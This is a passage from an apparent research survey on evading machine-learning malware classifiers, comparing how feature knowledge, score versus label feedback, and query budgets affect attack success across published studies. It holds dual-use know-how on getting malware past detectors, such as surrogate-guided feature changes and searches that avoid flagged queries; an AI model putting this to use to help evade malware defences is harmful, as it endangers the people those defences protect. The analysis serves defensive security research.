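| Which features weigh most | A few of those positions may have a large effect on the score of a particular trained model |
| Which features the attacker can change | The attacker cannot clear the position of a function that the program still needs |

An attacker can know which features a classifier uses without knowing how they are computed. For example, an attacker who knows that 1,024 positions in the feature vector describe imported function names, but doesn't have the hash function, cannot tell which position a new import would affect.

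Scaling causes a similar problem because it often depends on the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) rescales each Windows feature to run from 0 to 1, using its smallest and largest values in the training set. If a feature runs from 0 to 300 in the defender's data and from 0 to 60 in the attacker's, a value of 30 becomes 0.10 for the defender and 0.50 for the attacker, who may then misjudge how much a change matters. Decision trees mostly avoid this problem because they only compare each value with a cut-off, and rescaling keeps the order. An attacker can also avoid this mistake by using the statistics of the features across the defender's dataset, which are available to both the gray-box attacker and the better-informed one in Rashid and Such's *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial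 Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023).

An attacker who knows φ may still not know which features the trained model f relies on most, because two vendors could compute the same 2,381 numbers and train models that rely on different ones. An attacker who can't inspect f can estimate each feature's importance on a surrogate model, often with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one file into a contribution from each feature.

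An attacker may know everything about φ and f and still be unable to change an important feature without breaking the program. Suciu and colleagues treat the ability to change features in a working file separately from knowledge and call it leverage. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) likewise separate the attacker's knowledge of the feature set from the attacker's control over the features.

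Attackers may know many more features than they can change. Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker can change only 17 of the 2,381 Windows features without damaging the file, a figure they take from earlier work. For their Android data, they assume that the attacker can add any of 16,978 features. The count for Windows PE files depends on the attacker's tools and on whether it includes features that change only as a side effect. Rosenberg and colleagues treat 96 features in one group alone as easy to change. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) gives an example of side effects in which features record short sequences of system calls, so one inserted call changes several features.

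McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, varied the changes an attacker could make to Android malware while keeping the attacker's knowledge constant. They trained an attack program by trial and error to choose from a fixed set of changes, with full access to the target classifiers and complete knowledge of them. The defenders had hardened these classifiers by retraining them on evasive samples made with half of the available changes. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded on 8.7% of the malware, while one that could use all of the changes succeeded on 91.3%. The extra changes were probably especially effective because they were new to the hardened classifiers.

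### An exact copy of the features against a rough one

Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, compared exact and rough feature knowledge at the antivirus company McAfee. Their target was a proprietary four-layer neural network trained on millions of samples. Its input was one number for each of 491 Windows API functions, which programs call to use the operating system. Each number was based on how often a program called that function, and was transformed and scaled to between 0 and 1.

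The gray-box attacker knows the features but neither the model nor the training data. For this attacker, Huang and colleagues trained a five-layer surrogate, which they call a substitute model, and used its gradients to choose which calls to add. They removed no calls, so that the malware would keep working. They then gave the target the altered feature vectors of 28,874 malicious samples.

When the attacker knew the exact 491 features and changed two per sample, the target's detection rate fell to 0.147, and 24,630 samples evaded it. In the next experiment, the attacker knew that the features were API calls but not how the target transformed the counts, so the surrogate received a 1 if a function appeared in a program's log and a 0 if it didn't. The attack still worked against the surrogate, but the target's detection rate was 0.695.

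The target also missed some unaltered malware, so the rough version lowered detection by even less than the second figure suggests. On a smaller test set, from which Huang and colleagues had removed duplicates, the target detected 88.3% of the unaltered samples. If that rate held for the full set, the attack lowered detection by about 74 percentage points with the exact features and about 19 with the rough ones.

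Knowing the exact features seems to have helped this attacker a lot, but it is less clear which part of that knowledge mattered. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the attacker in the rough version still had the list of 491 functions, so the attack may have been less effective only because the attacker lacked the calculation, or because the attacker lacked the list as well. They also don't state how many features the attack changed to reach 0.695.

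The experiment is also limited because its features come from logs of API calls recorded under four versions of Windows, so the classifier isn't purely static. Static analysis of a PE file can show which functions the program imports, but not how often it will call them. If the target used only present-or-absent values, an attacker who guessed that format would be at no disadvantage.

The comparison with the white-box attack isn't a fair test of how much knowledge helps the attacker either, because the white-box result is for twelve changed features and the gray-box result is for two. Huang and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.099 for the white-box attack and attribute the gray-box attack's weaker result to the attacker having less information.

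The surrogate may also have been trained on data that the threat model rules out. Its training set had 57,170 records, exactly as many as the McAfee training set that the paper describes, which is a sample of the target's training data. Equal sizes don't prove that the records are the same, but the paper names no other source. If they are the same, 0.147 overstates what knowledge of the features achieves by itself.

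Duplicate samples may have helped the attack too. On the set without duplicates, the undefended target detected 30.4% of the samples from the exact-feature attack, about twice the rate in the main test, even though the attack could change roughly ten features instead of two. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also tried the attack on one real program whose source code they had. A security researcher made the change identified using the surrogate, and the target's confidence that the program was malicious fell from 98.43% to 0%. This is evidence that at least one of the feature-space changes could be made in a real program, but one program is too few to estimate a success rate.

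### An incomplete list

Rosenberg and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how EMBER computes its features but not which of them the target uses. The target was EMBER's decision-tree model, and the surrogate was a small neural network. Each model used a random 1,190 of the 2,381 features and trained on a separate half of the training data. According to the paper, the two models shared 32% of the 2,381 features, or about 760. If so, nearly two thirds of the surrogate's features were also in the target. Two independent random halves would share only about 25% on average, and the paper doesn't explain the higher figure.

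The attacker ranked the features by their importance to the surrogate, then changed important features that were easy to modify until the target classified the malware as benign. Rosenberg and colleagues repeated this with four methods of measuring importance, and with a random ranking as a control. The table gives the share of initially detected malware that evaded the target after the changes.

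| The attacker's surrogate has | Ranking by importance | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The target's training data and features | 37.7% | 36.4% |
| The target's features, but other training data | 34.4–35.1% | 11.5% |
| Other training data and partly different features | 34.0–34.4% | 0.1% |

When the training data already differed, having partly wrong features as well lowered the success rate by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Knowing which features weigh most mattered much more, since the random ranking became almost useless. The surrogate was a good source of that knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the two models' rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With partly different features, the agreement was 0.64 to 0.68 over the whole ranking but 0.92 to 0.93 when the measure gave more weight to the top, so the models disagreed mostly about features that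 hardly mattered.

Missing knowledge of the features hindered the attacker much less here than in Huang and colleagues' experiment. One reason is that the attacker here still had EMBER's exact calculations and lacked only part of the feature list. Another is that EMBER's features overlap in what they measure. Text added to a file, for example, affects both the string features and the byte-frequency features, so a change aimed at a feature the target lacks can alter one it has. The attacker could also check each attempt against the target's verdict and try again after a wrong guess. An attacker who gets only one attempt might be hindered more by an incomplete list.

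### Known and unknown feature extraction

In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested both cases, mainly on Android apps. Their attacker fully knows one detector and uses it to prepare samples for others. To choose which features to change, they multiplied the range of each feature's SHAP values by the number of samples in which its SHAP value is above the feature's average. The product is high for features that can shift the prediction a long way on many files. Of the features an attacker could change, they changed the 75 with the highest products.

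In the test with known features, the targets used the same feature extraction as the attacker's model, from an Android dataset called Drebin. Across three types of model, detection rates for the altered malware were between 0% and 45.67%, with one exception. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, still detected 83.75% of the samples prepared on a support vector machine. Sun and colleagues explain that 26 of the 75 features that mattered most to the random forest couldn't be changed, even though the attacker knew them.

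For the unknown case, Sun and colleagues submitted the apps to VirusTotal, an online service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and recorded the verdicts of 60 engines. An average of 33.69 engines flagged the original malware and 23.31 flagged the altered versions, a reduction of about 31%. In their introduction, they report that the samples bypass 36.69 of the 60 engines on average, but that number includes the 26.31 engines that had already missed the originals.

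A cruder attack, which used no model and chose features only by how often they appear in malicious and benign apps, brought the average down to 27.35 engines. So general knowledge of what Android apps contain was enough to achieve about 60% of the reduction.

The attacks are much less successful against the antivirus engines than against the research models, but unknown features are only one possible reason. Antivirus engines also use signatures and other rules, which may detect a file regardless of its feature vector. A cleaner test would use the same target throughout and vary only what the attacker knows about its features.

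Sun and colleagues also tested their method on Windows files, using models trained on SOREL-20M, a public collection of data from about 19 million PE files. They changed only the 17 features that Yang and colleagues also consider changeable. The attack worked well against three of the four model types and less well against a neural network. All four models used EMBER's feature extraction, so these tests don't show how the attack performs on Windows when the attacker doesn't know how features are extracted.

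### Models that read raw bytes

An attacker who knows that a model takes raw bytes, as MalConv does, already knows most of φ. Each feature is a byte, and the feature list is the file's bytes in order. The attacker may still not know some details of the calculation, such as how much of the file the model reads. Rosenberg and colleagues note that hardware usually limits the file size that such models can handle. An attacker who doesn't know the limit can't be sure that a particular change falls within the part the model reads.

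A description of the input doesn't reveal which bytes the model learned to weigh most heavily. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) illustrates how much this knowledge can matter. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 90% of the time when the attacker had the target model itself, but 35% of the time when the attacker had only a copy retrained from a different random starting point. With more retrained copies, the attacker did nearly as well as with the target.

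The assumption that an attacker "knows the features" is weak for a raw-byte model and much stronger for a model with hand-designed features. Papers that attack both under the same gray-box label give the two attackers different amounts of help. But an attacker can sometimes succeed without using the same kind of features as the target. Song and colleagues found that evasive files transferred quite well between MalConv, which takes raw bytes as input, and a decision-tree model that uses EMBER's set of about 2,350 computed values.

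### Keeping the features secret

Huang and colleagues' results are the best argument for a vendor to keep its features secret, and McFadden and colleagues provide more evidence with three related sets of Android features. When they prepared evasive samples on a surrogate with the target's type of model and features, 59.4% evaded the target, compared with 42.5% when the surrogate used a different set of features. Secrecy can also mislead attackers about their chances. When Suciu and colleagues limited the attacker's knowledge of the features in a poisoning experiment, the attack seemed to succeed over 84% of the time on the attacker's side but did much worse against the victim.

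However, the same Android experiments suggest that attackers can make up much of the loss by querying the target. When McFadden and colleagues let their attack program continue against the target, with up to 20 queries per sample and only hard labels in return, it succeeded on 96.6% of the malware when the surrogate and target used the same features and on 78.8% when they used different ones. The losses were concentrated in pairs where one side used the smallest feature set, with 379 features. From a surrogate with so few features, the attacker learns about only a small part of a larger target, and a target with so few features is unaffected by many of the attacker's changes.

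PE features are also hard to keep secret because many static classifiers measure similar ones. EMBER's feature code is public, and SOREL-20M reuses it. Song and colleagues found relatively high transfer between two commercial antivirus products and point out that both give weight to the same property of PE files. If a product computes its features on the customer's computer, as in Kaspersky's gray-box scenario, an attacker can also recover them by reverse engineering.

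Secretly choosing some features from a public set reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't give much protection. In Rosenberg and colleagues' experiment, dropping half of the features lowered the target's accuracy from 97.23% to 96.77% and barely slowed the attack. A feature that relies on information from outside the file or on an unusual calculation might protect better. Huang and colleagues' study is the only one of these studies that hides the calculation, and it has the problems described above.

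A defender can also switch off a random set of features during training and again for each classification, a defence that *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) discusses. Switching off many features makes the classifier less accurate, but a small random set is unlikely to include the ones the attacker relies on, since one earlier attack needed to change only 0.0004% of the features.

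The general objection to relying on secret features is Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) explains it as the rule that security should not rely too much on obscurity and that defenders should assume the attacker knows the system. *Wild Patterns* also warns that hiding information may not always help. A vendor can still keep its features secret under this principle, but the classifier's robustness shouldn't depend on that secrecy.

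Removing features that attackers can easily change is a different kind of defence, because it can work even if the attacker knows about it. *Against All Odds* (2020), which describes a winning defence from an evasion contest, left out one group of EMBER features after early tests showed that attackers could manipulate it. Sun and colleagues retrained an Android detector without the 220 features that their method ranked highest. It detected 78.2% of a set of altered samples, compared with less than 15% for the original detector, but its detection rate on unaltered malware was about 7 percentage points lower. They didn't design the altered samples to evade the retrained detector, so some of the improvement may depend on the attacker not knowing which features were removed.

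## Score feedback and what it tells the attacker

An attacker who doesn't know a classifier's features can make up for much of that missing knowledge by querying it, as McFadden and colleagues found with Android malware. How much each query helps depends on what the classifier returns. The defender usually decides that, and a common suggestion is to return only the verdict, not the score.

### From no answer to an exact score

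| Feedback | What the attacker observes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The classifier runs inside an organisation that accepts no files from outsiders |
| Delayed or indirect sign | An event that depends partly on the verdict | The malware contacts the attacker's server a week later, or never does |
| Hard label | "Malicious" or "benign" | A mail service delivers an attachment or rejects it |
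| Coarse grade | One of a few bands | A scanner reports low, medium or high risk |
| Exact score | The number f(φ(x)) | An online service reports a probability of 0.97 |

Indirect signs of detection are ambiguous. If the malware never contacts the attacker's server, the classifier may have caught it, another defence may have blocked it, or the recipient may never have opened it.

*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) uses a mail service as its motivating example. The attacker emails malware to their own account and sees whether it arrives. This gives the classifier's hard label only if the mail service has no other filter. If the service also checks signatures, a rejection doesn't reveal whether the classifier or the signature check caught the file.

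In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) describe the hard label as the least an online classification service could return. They also call score-based attacks "white-box", even when the attacker knows nothing about the model's structure.

Knowing the threshold τ is separate from seeing scores. An attacker who sees only labels gains almost nothing from learning that τ is 0.62, because they have no score to compare with it. An attacker who sees only scores needs τ to know when to stop modifying the file. PDFrate, the online service that Šrndić and Laskov attacked, returned an estimated probability of maliciousness for any PDF file. Each organisation acting on such estimates could choose its own threshold, which the attacker wouldn't see.

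If the classifier returns both the score and the label, the attacker can narrow down the threshold τ. For example, if a file scoring 0.64 is labeled "malicious" and one scoring 0.60 is labeled "benign", τ is above 0.60 and no higher than 0.64. A score without τ is not strictly better than a label, because the attacker can tell which changes help but not when the attack has worked, which a label would show.

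### One file and three variants

Suppose a malicious file scores 0.97 and the threshold τ is 0.62. The attacker makes three variants that still work, and A scores 0.93, B scores 0.96 and C scores 0.98. An attacker who sees these scores can rank the variants, continue from A and drop the change that produced C. An attacker who sees only labels gets "malicious" for all four files and has no reason to prefer A to C.

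If each round of three variants lowered the best score by another 0.04, the attacker who sees scores would reach 0.61 after nine rounds, or 27 queries. The attacker who sees only labels could make the same changes and see no sign of progress for the first eight rounds.

Real searches are rarely this straightforward. Anderson and colleagues note that a score shows only the immediate effect of a single change. Further changes to variant A might not help, and the change in C might become useful after a different change.

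Whether a coarse score separates the variants depends on where its boundaries lie. If the classifier rounds to one decimal place, A gets 0.9 and the other files get 1.0, so the attacker can still pick out A. If it reports only that a score is between 0.90 and 1.00, all four files look the same.

An attacker can also use scores before changing anything, to see which of several malicious files is closest to the threshold. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) reports that most files with original scores below 0.95 could evade PDFrate after a short sequence of changes. The files that needed long sequences tended to start with higher scores.

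### Why bits are only an upper limit

Information theory offers a rough way to compare the levels. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits on average. A hard label has two possible values, so its limit is 1 bit. A score from 0.00 to 1.00 with two decimals has 101, which gives

log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits

PDFrate's score is the fraction of 1,000 decision trees that vote "malicious". It has 1,001 possible values and a limit of about 10 bits.

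An answer reaches its limit only if the attacker considers every value equally likely beforehand. When an attacker modifies malware, "malicious" is usually the expected answer. If a share p of the queries returns "benign", a label carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. While Anderson and colleagues trained their attack program, between 1.2% and 4.9% of its changes produced a benign verdict, depending on the malware collection. By this formula, the average verdict carried between 0.10 and 0.28 bits. A "benign" at the lower rate carries more than 6 bits when it comes, but it comes about once in 80 queries.

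A score also carries less information than its maximum when the attacker can partly predict it. If the attacker expects a variant to score 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 or 0.98 with equal probability, the score carries 2 bits instead of 6.7.

The number of bits in a score also doesn't measure how useful the score is to the attacker. The difference between 0.96 and 0.97 may come from a side effect that the next change will cancel. The attacker also can't learn from the score, however precise, whether the modified file still works.

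### Searching with scores

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker sees exact scores, and they build the threshold into the search. They attacked two classifiers of PDF malware: a re-implementation of PDFrate, and Hidost, whose score is a file's distance from a learned boundary. For PDFrate, each variant x received the fitness value

0.5 − f(φ(x))

if a sandbox test showed that it was still malicious, and the lowest possible value if not. Since 0.5 was PDFrate's threshold, a positive value meant that the variant evaded it. For Hidost, where the threshold is zero, the fitness was the score with its sign reversed.

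Each run tested 48 variants at a time for up to 20 rounds, which allows about 960 queries. All 500 malicious files eventually evaded both classifiers, but some needed more than one run, and it took four sets of runs before every file evaded PDFrate. The search also reused sequences of changes that had worked on earlier files, so 960 is not the typical number of queries per file. Xu and colleagues ran both classifiers locally and assumed the defender would not adapt during the attack.

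Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, use scores differently. Their targets were MalConv, which reads raw bytes, and a decision-tree model trained on EMBER. The attacker tries to minimise

F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s), with at most T queries

where s is a choice of permitted changes, x ⊕ s is the changed file, and f here includes the extraction of features. C(s) is the amount of content added. The attacker sets λ: a large value favours small additions, and a small value favours a low score.

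The threshold τ does not appear in F, so the attacker can run this search without knowing it. With a large λ, however, the search may settle on a small addition that leaves the score above τ. In tests on 500 malicious files with 10 to 510 queries each, more queries gave lower detection rates and smaller additions. Demetrio and colleagues chose changes that should not affect how a program runs, so they did not use a sandbox to check each variant.

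### Searching with labels

Anderson and colleagues tested an attacker that saw only labels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The reward was 10 for a benign verdict and 0 for a malicious one, so the program could not tell a near miss from a useless change. The target was a decision-tree model with a threshold of 0.9, which gave about 1% false positives.

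They trained one attack program on each of four malware collections, with 50,000 changes per program, and then tested each one on 200 new files with up to ten changes per file. The table shows the evasion rates among files that the target had initially detected.

| Malware | Trained program | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| VirusShare collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a malware family | 10% | 9% |
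| BrowseFox, a type of adware | 19% | 18% |

Each test used at most 200 files, so a gap of one percentage point is no more than two files. The training therefore made little or no measurable difference, even though the program represented files with the same features as the target, an overlap that Anderson and colleagues expected to inflate the results. The true rates may also be lower, because only eight of ten evasive files they checked ran properly.

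Anderson and colleagues did not run the same attack with scores, so it is unclear whether label-only feedback caused these low rates. The permitted changes, the limit of ten per file or the learning method could be responsible instead.

Dang and colleagues found a way to build a graded signal out of labels. Their attacker has the target's verdicts and a separate sandbox test that shows whether a file still works. The attacker applies a long series of random changes to a file and records two distances: the number of changes until the verdict turns benign, r, and the number until the malware stops working, m. The file's grade is then

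m − r

If m is greater than r, the attack has succeeded, because the verdict turned benign while the malware still worked. Otherwise, a higher grade (m − r) means the file came closer to evading the classifier. For one file attacked against Hidost, m averaged 42 and r averaged 60, a grade of −18. A variant with averages of 45 and 55 would have a grade of −10, making it the better starting point, although the classifier labels both files malicious.

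An attacker can find r, the number of changes after which the verdict turns benign, without checking every change. In a series of 64 changes, checking the middle and then repeatedly halving the remaining stretch takes six verdicts, since 2⁶ = 64. Those six verdicts give the attacker a number with 64 possible values, which is close to the most information one two-decimal score could provide. The search assumes that a verdict never flips back after turning benign, and Dang and colleagues consider such a reversal unlikely under random changes. Their final method saves more queries by comparing several series at once.

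All 500 files that Xu and colleagues had used evaded both PDFrate and Hidost this way. Most files needed no more than 494 queries against PDFrate, and the hardest needed up to 786. The attack used more sandbox tests than queries, up to 1,237 for most files, and each test took about 45 seconds. The defender can't limit these tests because the attacker runs them privately.

### Scores and labels against the same target

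These studies differ in their targets, query limits and permitted changes, so the gap between 100% for Xu and colleagues and 24% for Anderson and colleagues doesn't show how much scores help an attacker. A few experiments come closer to a fair comparison.

Dang and colleagues compared their search with Xu and colleagues' on the same 500 files and classifiers, with a limit of about 2,500 queries per file. They switched off the reuse of earlier successes and lowered the thresholds to make evasion harder. The table also includes a simpler search they tested, which used labels and the sandbox but did not grade the files, so every attempt started again from the original.

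| Classifier and threshold | Scores (Xu and colleagues) | Graded signal from labels (Dang and colleagues) | Labels without grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PDFrate, 0.40 | 52% | 67% | 38% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 26% | 35% | 5% |
| Hidost, −0.25 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Hidost, −0.50 | 72% | 86% | 57% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 50% | 62% | 8% |

Dang and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of their graded signal. The first is that it includes information from the sandbox about how close a file is to breaking, whereas Xu and colleagues' search uses the sandbox only to reject broken files. The second is that classification scores are an unreliable guide, because attackers can make malware score as benign.

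Neither explanation means an attacker is better off without scores, because an attacker who sees scores and knows τ can work out the labels and run Dang and colleagues' search. The comparison with Xu and colleagues' search is also imperfect. Both searches made the same general kinds of change, but Dang and colleagues don't say whether both searches used the same pool of benign material. Xu and colleagues also chose their settings arbitrarily, so a tuned version of their search might do better.

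In the last column, which is easier to interpret, success without grading fell to 5% and 8% at the strictest thresholds, far below both other searches. An attacker facing a hard target seems to need some measure of progress, though not necessarily the defender's score.

Demetrio and colleagues compared attacks that receive scores with attacks that receive only labels, using the same targets, permitted changes and query limits. In the label-only version, they replaced the score f with 0 for a benign verdict and infinity for a malicious one. The search is then random until it finds an evasive file, after which it only tries to shrink the added content. They report that losing the scores did not substantially hinder the attack, because a sufficiently large permitted change usually evades the target.

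The attacker loses some control because λ no longer has any effect. The attacker also can't tell whether a file scores just below τ or far below it. A file the attacker keeps because it is small may therefore score close to the threshold, where the defender could catch it by lowering τ slightly.

Having only labels was a bigger handicap in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018). With the same number of queries, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time with scores and 88% with labels. However, the target classifiers used the sequence of system functions a program called while running, along with text strings, so they were not purely static.

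McFadden and colleagues tested a different use of scores in August 2026. Their black-box attack program, REPLICANT, learns beforehand from the verdicts of a surrogate model. They compared it with an attack that chooses at random and with three earlier Android attacks, adapted to take scores from the surrogate instead of the target. All five attacks could make the same changes and got only labels from the target, with at most 20 queries per file. In the closely matched surrogate-target pairs, both models were of the same type and used the same features and training period, but their training data differed.

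| Attack | Information from the surrogate | Closely matched pairs | All 1,764 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | Verdicts | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| APG | Scores | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| AdvDroidZero | Scores | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| EvadeDroid | Scores | 69.7% | 56.6% |
| Random choices | None | 62.6% | 59.4% |

REPLICANT also used the fewest queries, averaging 3.6 per file on the matched pairs and 7.4 over all pairs. McFadden and colleagues argue that the other attacks fit the surrogate's scores too closely, which makes them less effective when the target differs from the surrogate. APG's results are consistent with this, since its lead over random choices was about 15 points on the matched pairs but only 6 over all pairs.

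But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scores. REPLICANT learns from many files before it attacks a new one, while the three earlier attacks work on each file separately. That could account for much of its lead. Design details also matter, since McFadden and colleagues adapted five other reinforcement-learning designs to the same conditions, and these scored 5.6 to 22.2 points below REPLICANT over all pairs.

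McFadden and colleagues also seem to consider true scores valuable. In the white-box version of REPLICANT, which they use to test hardened classifiers, each change earns a reward proportional to the drop in the target's score. They report that this reward speeds up training.

### Does hiding the score protect a classifier?

Researchers have disagreed for a decade about whether hiding a classifier's scores protects it from attack. Xu and colleagues write that hiding scores would make their search much harder and might make it infeasible, but they doubt it would help much against an attacker who can guess what types of features the target uses. Dang and colleagues, who call the defence ineffective, cite them as suggesting that hiding scores would be enough to stop such attacks, which is a stronger claim than Xu and colleagues make.

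Much depends on how rare evasive variants are. Suppose 5% of an attacker's random variants would evade the target, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Such an attacker has little need for scores. McFadden and colleagues' random choices may be an example. They evaded the target for about 60% of the malware with up to 20 queries. If only one variant in 1,000 would evade the target, the chance of finding one in 20 queries falls to 2%, and the attacker needs a way to measure progress. Hiding the score therefore helps more when the classifier is already hard to evade.

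Even then, the attacker may be able to get a score for every variant by privately querying a surrogate model. These scores are more useful the more closely the surrogate's features, model type and training data resemble the target's. They don't have to be accurate as long as they rank the variants roughly correctly. In the example above, suppose the surrogate gives the original file 0.88 and variants A, B and C scores of 0.79, 0.85 and 0.90. The attacker would correctly choose A. If the surrogate gave A 0.91 instead, the attacker would discard the best variant.

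Xu and colleagues used Hidost's scores to develop evasive variants of 500 files. For 388 of the files, or 77.6%, the variants also evaded PDFrate, which the search had never queried. Variants developed with PDFrate's scores evaded Hidost for only two files. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the features, because changes that work against Hidost also affect PDFrate's features, while changes that work against PDFrate have little effect on Hidost's. A vendor that hides its scores therefore can't be sure whether variants developed with another classifier's scores will evade its own.

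An attacker who has extracted the model from installed software, as in Ponte and colleagues' 2026 paper, can calculate the scores directly and doesn't need a surrogate.

Xu and colleagues also discuss adding random noise to the score. Suppose the classifier draws new noise for each query, with a standard deviation of 0.05. To tell variant A at 0.93 from the original at 0.97, the attacker can submit each file n times and compare the averages. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(2/n). Reducing that to 0.02, half the gap between the two scores, takes 13 queries per file, or 26 in total instead of two. If the classifier always adds the same noise to the same file, repeating the query won't help.

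Another proposal is to answer each query with a model picked at random from several that use different features. Dang and colleagues say their results show that this is ineffective too, but they tested only classifiers that always give the same verdict for the same file. Their method of locating the turning point could go wrong if verdicts near the threshold varied. They suggest randomly flipping some of these verdicts as a possible defence, but say it needs more study.

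Hiding scores also makes a classifier less useful to legitimate users, an effect these attack studies don't measure. A security team with 500 flagged files and time to inspect 50 can start with the highest scores, but can't rank the files by label alone. A customer who gets too many false alarms can't raise the threshold without the scores. And a software developer whose harmless program is labeled "malicious" can't tell whether it scored 0.97 or only 0.63, in which case a minor change to the program might fix the problem.

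A vendor could show scores to paying customers and only labels to the public, although an attacker can become a customer. Coarse grades would help the security team somewhat, but an attacker could also use each boundary between grades to track progress toward the threshold.

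## Limits on queries and the risk of being noticed

Scores and labels help an attacker only while the attacker can keep querying the target. A threat model should therefore state how many queries the attacker can make, whether later queries can depend on earlier answers, and what each query reveals to the defender. Song and colleagues give their attacker "a limited number of attempts", which could mean 10 or 10,000 without the figure from their experiments.

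### From no queries to unlimited access

| Access | What the attacker can do | What the defender sees during preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | Prepare files without any answer from the target, then release them | Nothing |
| One final submission | Prepare offline, then submit a single file | Nothing |
| Bounded budget | Submit up to N files, and perhaps revise them after each answer | Up to N related files |
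| Unlimited | Continue until a file evades the target | A long series of related files |

An offline attacker can still release many files at once. Suppose each prepared file has a 30% chance of evading the target. With one final submission, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time. With ten different files and independent chances, at least one gets through with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Files prepared on the same surrogate model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure is probably lower. But if a paper counts an attack as successful when any of ten files evades the target, its success rate doesn't apply to an attacker who has only one try.

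The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on whether each query can use earlier verdicts. Dang and colleagues' halving search needs only six verdicts for a series of 64 changes because each verdict determines the next query. An attacker who had to submit all the files before seeing any verdict would need 63.

The limit also needs a unit, such as queries per file or queries per attacker. At 20 queries per file, an attacker with 500 files could send the same vendor 10,000 queries. Preparation can also use far more queries than the final attack. Each of Anderson and colleagues' attack programs made 50,000 queries during training and at most 2,000 in its test on 200 files, for a total of up to 260 queries per test file.

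### What a flagged query costs

Even a precise count treats all queries as equal. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that they rarely are. A security service expects harmless files and does nothing special when it gets one. A query that the classifier labels malicious, which they call a flagged query, may lead the service to slow down or close the sender's account. They propose measuring an attack by

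cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic price of any query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flagged one.

One attack might make 1,000 queries and have 900 flagged, while another makes 5,000 and has 50 flagged. If each query carries a penalty of 1 and each flag adds p, the total penalty is 1,000 + 900p for the first attack and 5,000 + 50p for the second.

| Extra price of a flag, p | 1,000 queries, 900 flagged | 5,000 queries, 50 flagged |
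|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 5,050 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 91,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 901,000 | 55,000 |

The costs are equal when 850p = 4,000, or p ≈ 4.7. The attack with fewer queries has a lower cost than the one with five times as many only when p is below this value. As p grows, its cost approaches 900/50 = 18 times that of the other attack.

Real penalties don't rise this evenly. Debenedetti and colleagues cite Meta's rule that an account is blocked from posting for a day after seven violations. If a malware service allowed seven flags per account, the first attack would need 129 accounts and the second eight. A fixed penalty per flag also can't capture the risk that a single flagged file leads an analyst to write a signature for the whole malware family, which would make every remaining query pointless.

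### Attacks that avoid flags

Debenedetti and colleagues tested five published label-only attacks on an image classifier, counting a query as flagged if the classifier returned the image's original class. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. Attacks on malware classifiers can be even more conspicuous. By the same measure, more than 95% of the queries during Anderson and colleagues' training would count as flagged.

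To reduce the number of flags, Debenedetti and colleagues changed how an attack locates the boundary between the two labels. If 64 steps separate a harmless image from the image the attacker wants to disguise, the usual method is to test the middle step and keep halving the range. Testing one step at a time from the harmless end takes longer, but the attacker can stop at the first flag. A compromise is to test every eighth step until one is flagged, then test the seven steps before it in order.

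| Search | Queries | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 6 | About 3 |
| Strides of eight, then single steps | Up to about 16 | Up to 2 |
| Single steps from the harmless end | Up to 64 | 1 |

All three methods give the attacker the same 6 bits of information about the boundary's location. Halving yields about 2 bits per flag, while single steps yield all 6 for one flag.

Debenedetti and colleagues used 200 images to test the idea on a commercial detector of sexual images. An attack called RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while their modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Under the cost formula, the modified version has the lower total whenever a flag is given at least 0.92 times the weight of an ordinary query, a condition that is easy to meet. The detector did not penalise flagged queries, so the experiment counted flags but did not test how a defender would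 respond to them.

On ImageNet, a standard image collection, another variant reduced the HopSkipJump attack's flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but increased its unflagged queries from about 800 to more than a million. This is worthwhile only if a flagged query is over 3,000 times as harmful to the attacker as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the variant may or may not be worthwhile.

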